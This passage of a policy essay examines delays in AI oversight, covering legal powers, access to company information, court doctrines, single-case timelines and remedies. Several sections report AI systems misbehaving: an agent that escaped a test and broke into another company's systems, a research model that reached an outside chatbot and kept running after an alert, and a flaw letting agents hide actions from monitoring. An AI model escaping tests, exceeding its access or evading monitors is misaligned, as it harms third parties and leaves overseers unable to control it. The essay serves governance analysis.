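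The British record fits the critics' argument better, since ministers promised a law in 2024 but still rely on voluntary testing. But the government had other reasons to wait, including a wish to stay close to the Trump administration and a long dispute over AI and copyright, so it might have delayed the law just as long without an institute.

The two views also depend on each other more than their supporters admit. AI developers may be opening their models to the institutes partly because they expect regulation and want to influence it, just as railroads probably obeyed Massachusetts's advisory board because they feared the legislature. If legislators decided that voluntary testing was enough, companies would have less reason to keep allowing it.

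## Which delay matters most for AI oversight

Leading AI developers usually replace their best model within about a year, and the older American commissions often took longer than that to finish a single case. For each agency, the table shows the number of years from its founding until it could lawfully use the main power it originally lacked, until it first used that power, and until a court upheld it. A dash means there is no clear date.

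| Agency and power | Founded | Power usable | First use | Court approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad commission, binding maximum rates | 1887 | 19.6 | 20.8 or less | 22.9 |
| Trade commission, penalties under its main law | 1914 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Trade commission, penalties under the Clayton Act | 1914 | 44.8 | 48 or less | – |
| Labor boards, orders to employers | 1933 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
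| Securities commission, fines on ordinary companies | 1934 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Consumer bureau, most new powers | 2010 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Digital Markets Unit, rules for large platforms | 2021 | 3.7 | 5.2 | None yet |
| British and American AI institutes, any binding power | 2023 | None after 3.1 | – | – |
| EU AI Office, requests and fines | 2024 | 2.4 | 2.5 | None yet |

These figures can't serve as a forecast. The eight completed waits for a usable power average 19 years and have a median of about 12, but none lasted between 4 and 19 years. Recent waits look short partly because little time has passed. An agency founded in 2021 can't have waited more than five years and eight months by December 2026, and any that are still waiting will push the average up later. The list also leaves out most agencies that governments abolished before they gained any powers. Each wait depends on which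 power counts as the missing one, so the securities commission looks slowest even though it could stop a sale of shares from its first year.

The table is more useful for telling the different delays apart. An AI regulator may have to wait for legal powers, for information and people who can interpret it, for court approval, and for each case to end.

### Legal powers

The wait for legal powers is the only one of these delays that can last forever, because a legislature, unlike a court, never has to act. The trade commission asked for civil penalties in 1919 and got them in 1938. Britain's government promised in 2024 to make AI testing agreements binding and still hadn't done so by early December 2026. Until a legislature acts, a company can release a model even after an AI institute's staff find a serious flaw in it.

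In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots, Liu (2026) proposes measuring the delay from when someone verifies a warning sign to when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers material help. Public statements and early consultations don't count. By this standard, Congress had not responded by early December to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, despite several bills.

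But recent legal powers have had less immediate effect than this argument would suggest. California could seek penalties under its new AI law from January 2026, but its attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws instead. The EU AI Office had sent letters but apparently imposed nothing in its first four months with full powers. Britain's Digital Markets Unit took 17 months to impose its first rule. An agency needs months or years to find the people to use a power that a legislature with enough votes can create in a day.

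### Information and people who can interpret it

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its own models. The company concluded that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, reviewed the fuller internal version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator with only the public report would have had a more favorable view of it. The review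 was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing.

METR found a similar difference between the public and private versions of the report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the gain at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that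 the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The public still can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

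Outsiders can also find faults that the company doesn't know about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this. A formal request for documents would probably not have uncovered the flaw, because OpenAI couldn't have documented a problem it hadn't noticed.

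The railroad commission is the best evidence against putting information first, but the prices it tried to lower were already public. It usually won in court when it asked for information and almost always lost when it asked for lower prices, so merchants went on paying the old prices. Everyone knew that first-class freight from Cincinnati to Knoxville cost 76 cents, and the commission needed an enforceable order to change it. When an AI model is unreleased, a regulator may not know that any order is needed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. Until then, outsiders knew only what the company and its selected partners told them.

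Access doesn't help much without enough people. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security specialists. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," because reading the internal reports would take up most of their time. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the plan and hopes other companies will copy it.

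SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last objection is hard to answer. A statute could prevent companies from revoking access, but would not by itself supply the staff. The EU AI Office has the legal right to test models but still lacks a secure place to test the most advanced ones.

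### Court approval

An American AI regulator would face obstacles from two legal doctrines that had not taken their present form when Congress created the consumer bureau in 2010.

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for its most far-reaching decisions. A plausible reading of general language isn't enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to require power plants to use the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that those words did not let the agency set limits designed to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources.

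In 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the rule that made judges accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Herring fishermen had challenged a federal agency that wanted boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute didn't clearly specify who should pay in that fishery. A lower court accepted the agency's interpretation as reasonable. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told judges to find the best interpretation themselves.

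Suppose Congress tells an AI regulator to take "appropriate measures" against catastrophic risk, and the regulator orders a developer to delay a model for three months. The developer sues, arguing that the words cover testing and reporting but not a ban on release. Before 2024 the regulator could have won by showing that its interpretation was reasonable. Now it has to convince the judges that its interpretation is correct. If the model would have hundreds of millions of users, they may also require the statute to mention stopping releases explicitly. A statute saying that the regulator "may prohibit the release of a model" would settle most of the dispute.

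The 1897 ruling against the railroad commission worked in much the same way, since Justice Brewer reasoned that a power as large as rate-setting could never be implied. But Brewer was writing only about the power to set future prices. The modern doctrine can apply to almost any power, and agencies find it hard to predict which questions judges will consider major. A modern agency is better off than the railroad commission on questions of fact, because judges don't ordinarily retry them. If the statute clearly lets a regulator act against an "imminent" danger, the regulator's technical judgment about a particular model should still carry weight.

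A developer could also argue that the rules violate freedom of speech. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms used in AI models but not the models' weights. They expect a system of release approvals to survive a legal challenge, though a scheme to keep AI research secret would face a heavy presumption that it is unconstitutional. The law on software remains unsettled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein successfully challenged a licensing rule that stopped him from publishing an encryption program, but the Supreme Court never decided the case.

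In the EU, a company that challenges a Commission decision in the General Court has to obey it in the meantime unless the court's president suspends it. To get a suspension, the company has to show an arguable case and an urgent risk of serious harm that a later victory couldn't repair. The judge also weighs the company's interest against the public's. Financial loss rarely qualifies, because the EU can repay money, but revealing a secret to competitors can't be undone. In September 2023 the president let Amazon postpone publishing a database of the advertisements on its site. A judge at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed this six months later. An AI developer could make a similar argument about handing over its source code or weights, although the Commission would keep them confidential.

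Either side can appeal the General Court's final judgment to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. Going through both courts can take years. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results and gave it 90 days to stop. Google lost in the General Court in November 2021 and in the Court of Justice in September 2024, more than seven years after the Commission's decision. But the lawsuit did not suspend the order, so Google changed its search pages in 2017. Competitors complained that the change did too little.

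Court approval is therefore a serious problem mainly when firms can ignore orders while they sue, or when the statute is so vague that the agency could lose in court. Careful drafting can mostly solve both problems. An agency may also decide not to issue an order because it expects to lose, and a count of court cases would miss this effect.

### A single case

An agency may have legal powers, good evidence and the courts' support and still take years to deal with one company. The first penalty judgment against the sellers of Geritol came ten years after the trade commission's complaint. A modern regulator can be slow even without a lawsuit. Google does not have to comply fully with the Digital Markets Unit's first requirement until about 26 months after the investigation began. That is more than six times as long as Anthropic waited to make its Mythos-class models generally available.

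Much of the time in a case goes to hearing the company's side, and some of that time is worth keeping because evidence about dangerous capabilities can be ambiguous, and a regulator that stops a safe model harms its users as well as its developer. An order can also outlast the model that prompted it. If a regulator spends two years proving that a company doesn't monitor its agents properly, an order to improve the monitoring will apply to the next model too, but an order about one version of a model would probably be useless by then.

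Most cases also end early. The securities commission changed many companies' behavior through settlements, and OpenAI fixed two flaws within a business day after American government testers reported them. Delay in a single case matters most when the remedy would cost the company a lot, because the company then has the strongest reason to fight.

### What the delays cost at the present speed of AI

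The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and the best agent that October scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. The best score rose 38.8 percentage points in about 13 months, or almost 3 points a month.

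If a legislature had passed a law in October 2025 that gave an oversight agency its powers a year later, it would have done so when AI agents succeeded at one project in 40. Just after the powers took effect, the best agent succeeded at about two in five.

Extending the trend into the future is much riskier. A straight line soon passes 100%, so a second method extends the growth in the odds (successes per failure) instead. The best agent's odds rose 27-fold, from about 0.026 to 0.70. The table applies both methods to delays beginning in November 2026.

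| Delay | Best score at the end, straight line | Best score at the end, constant growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| One-year wait for powers | 77% | 94% |
| 18-month start-up period | 95% | 99% |
| Five-year lawsuit | 100% after about 20 months | Above 99% after about 20 months |

Neither column is a prediction. Progress could slow down, and the index measures paid work rather than danger. But a test can stop distinguishing between models well before a five-year lawsuit ends, and a regulator would then need people who can design a new test.

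The delays also affect different numbers of companies. Suppose there are five leading developers. A one-year wait for the regulator's powers would mean five company-years without enforceable oversight, and an 18-month start-up period would mean seven and a half. A five-year lawsuit by one developer would mean five if the court suspended the order, and none if the order stayed in force. The lawsuit is by far the longest delay, but it may do the least harm. Its total would rise if the other four developers refused to comply until it ended.

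### Thirty-five seconds and three weeks

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs that use its models. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws the job's permission, and all output from the job ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission.

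A regulator works far more slowly than Control Room. EU rules give a model provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. If a request for information also allowed 21 days, the provider would have about 52,000 times as long to reply as Control Room takes to stop a job.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an AI agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, apparently in the Hugging Face attack. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agent took over four and a half days. At that pace, it would take one or two actions in 35 seconds and about 82,000 in three weeks. According to California's complaint, the attack lasted two and a half days, which would make the pace nearly twice as fast.

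The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In September 2026, before Control Room existed, a research model at OpenAI found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the job continued for about two and a half hours until staff shut it down by hand. OpenAI said there had been confusion about whether the job should have stopped. At the pace of the July attack, an agent could have taken about 400 actions in that time.

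A regulator is unlikely to catch an incident like this while it is happening, but it can check beforehand whether the company has a working switch, whether the monitoring system captures what the agents do, and who has the authority to stop a job. The flaw that METR and Redwood found could have made even an instant switch useless, since nobody stops a job that looks normal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release, and has its strongest models try to break out of their test environments. These precautions are useful, but outsiders need inside access to judge how well they work, and without a law OpenAI can change them whenever it likes.

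The most important delay for AI is probably the wait for reliable inside information and for people who can interpret it. Emergency powers don't help a regulator that can't recognize an emergency. The SAFE AI Act has this weakness because it would allow halt orders long before evaluators arrive. The most urgent obstacle still varies by place. Britain and the United States most need a statute, because their institutes have skilled testers but companies can turn them away. The EU has a statute but is short of testers and places to test.

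### Reasons not to hurry

An agency without powers can still learn its job, as the Digital Markets Unit did. Its skill may also win it some access. Anthropic let Britain's AI institute test Mythos before the EU AI Office could, perhaps because the British testers' help was valuable to the company. These are reasons to found an agency early, but they don't justify withholding its powers. An agency that can demand documents will also learn faster than one that can only request them.

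A stronger reason for patience is that hasty laws can lock in bad rules. Liu describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest to control once they are obvious. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computing power, a dangerous model could fall below the Act's threshold. A regulator could correct this if the statute let it change the definition, but Congress might take years to change it.

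Haste can also help companies shape the rules. In 2026, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Thezvi thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Legislators in a hurry might have accepted the trade. The risk is much smaller for a power to demand information, because it leaves the choice of safety methods open.

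Courts may be able to hold AI companies responsible without a new agency. Hilbert describes several ways Americans have already held technology companies responsible under existing law. A jury awarded damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube. In a case about the chatbot company Character Technologies, a judge treated a chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. Another case, against a company that supplied AI for screening job applicants, relied on the law of agency, under which an employer can be liable for its agents' actions.

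Hilbert also identifies gaps that matter for dangerous models. Someone has to prove fault in a system that even its developers don't fully understand, and divide responsibility among the many people who built it. Some harms appear only after release, and courts may not provide remedies fast enough. A large damages award might make companies more careful before the next release, but it can't undo a catastrophe.

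Existing regulators can sometimes act before harm occurs. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so it must now answer to the securities commission for what it tells investors about its risks. If the commission found an important falsehood in the filing, it could stop the sale, a power it has had since the 1930s. But the commission's job is to protect investors, so a company could describe a dangerous model accurately in its filing and then release it.

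### Remedies for each delay

| Remedy | Delay it shortens | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers in force from the first day | Legal powers | Most of the consumer bureau's powers, on paper | The agency may lack the people or leaders to use them |
| Automatic start date | Legal powers | EU powers over model providers | Legislators can postpone it |
| Guaranteed access to models | Information | EU power to test models | Needs skilled staff and secure facilities |
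| Explicit statutory wording | Court approval | The railroad rate power of 1906 | Legislators have to agree on it |
| Orders that bind during an appeal | Court approval | Securities law of 1934 | A mistaken order does damage until a court cancels it |
| Interim orders | A single case | Suspension of railroad rate increases from 1910 | The agency has to act on incomplete evidence |

Powers that start immediately work best for duties that need little preparation, such as keeping records, answering questions truthfully and admitting inspectors. New staff could also study the records and answers while they wrote more complicated standards.

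An automatic start date is a reasonable compromise if legislators can't agree to begin at once. Companies know when to be ready, and opponents need another vote to delay the law. In 2026 EU legislators voted to delay the high-risk rules but not the powers over model providers. Setting a date doesn't give the agency staff, so it should get its budget well before then. If hiring takes a year and a half, an agency that gets its budget on the day its powers begin will spend most of that time unable to use them properly.

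METR and the government institutes now depend on invitations from companies. A law could instead guarantee examiners the right to read the full risk report, interview employees and test models before the company uses them internally. Companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, so the law should also punish leaks. The two researchers from METR and Redwood used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. A government could copy that arrangement, but it would need many more researchers.

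Interim orders are the closest a regulator can come to Control Room. If an examiner found that a model could hide its actions from the company's monitors, the regulator could pause the model's release for 30 days while both sides gathered evidence. The order should expire unless the regulator justifies an extension, and the company should get a quick hearing before a judge. That would shorten the most dangerous part of a case while keeping the company's right to contest the rest. But the regulator would need to know about the flaw first, so interim orders work best alongside guaranteed access.
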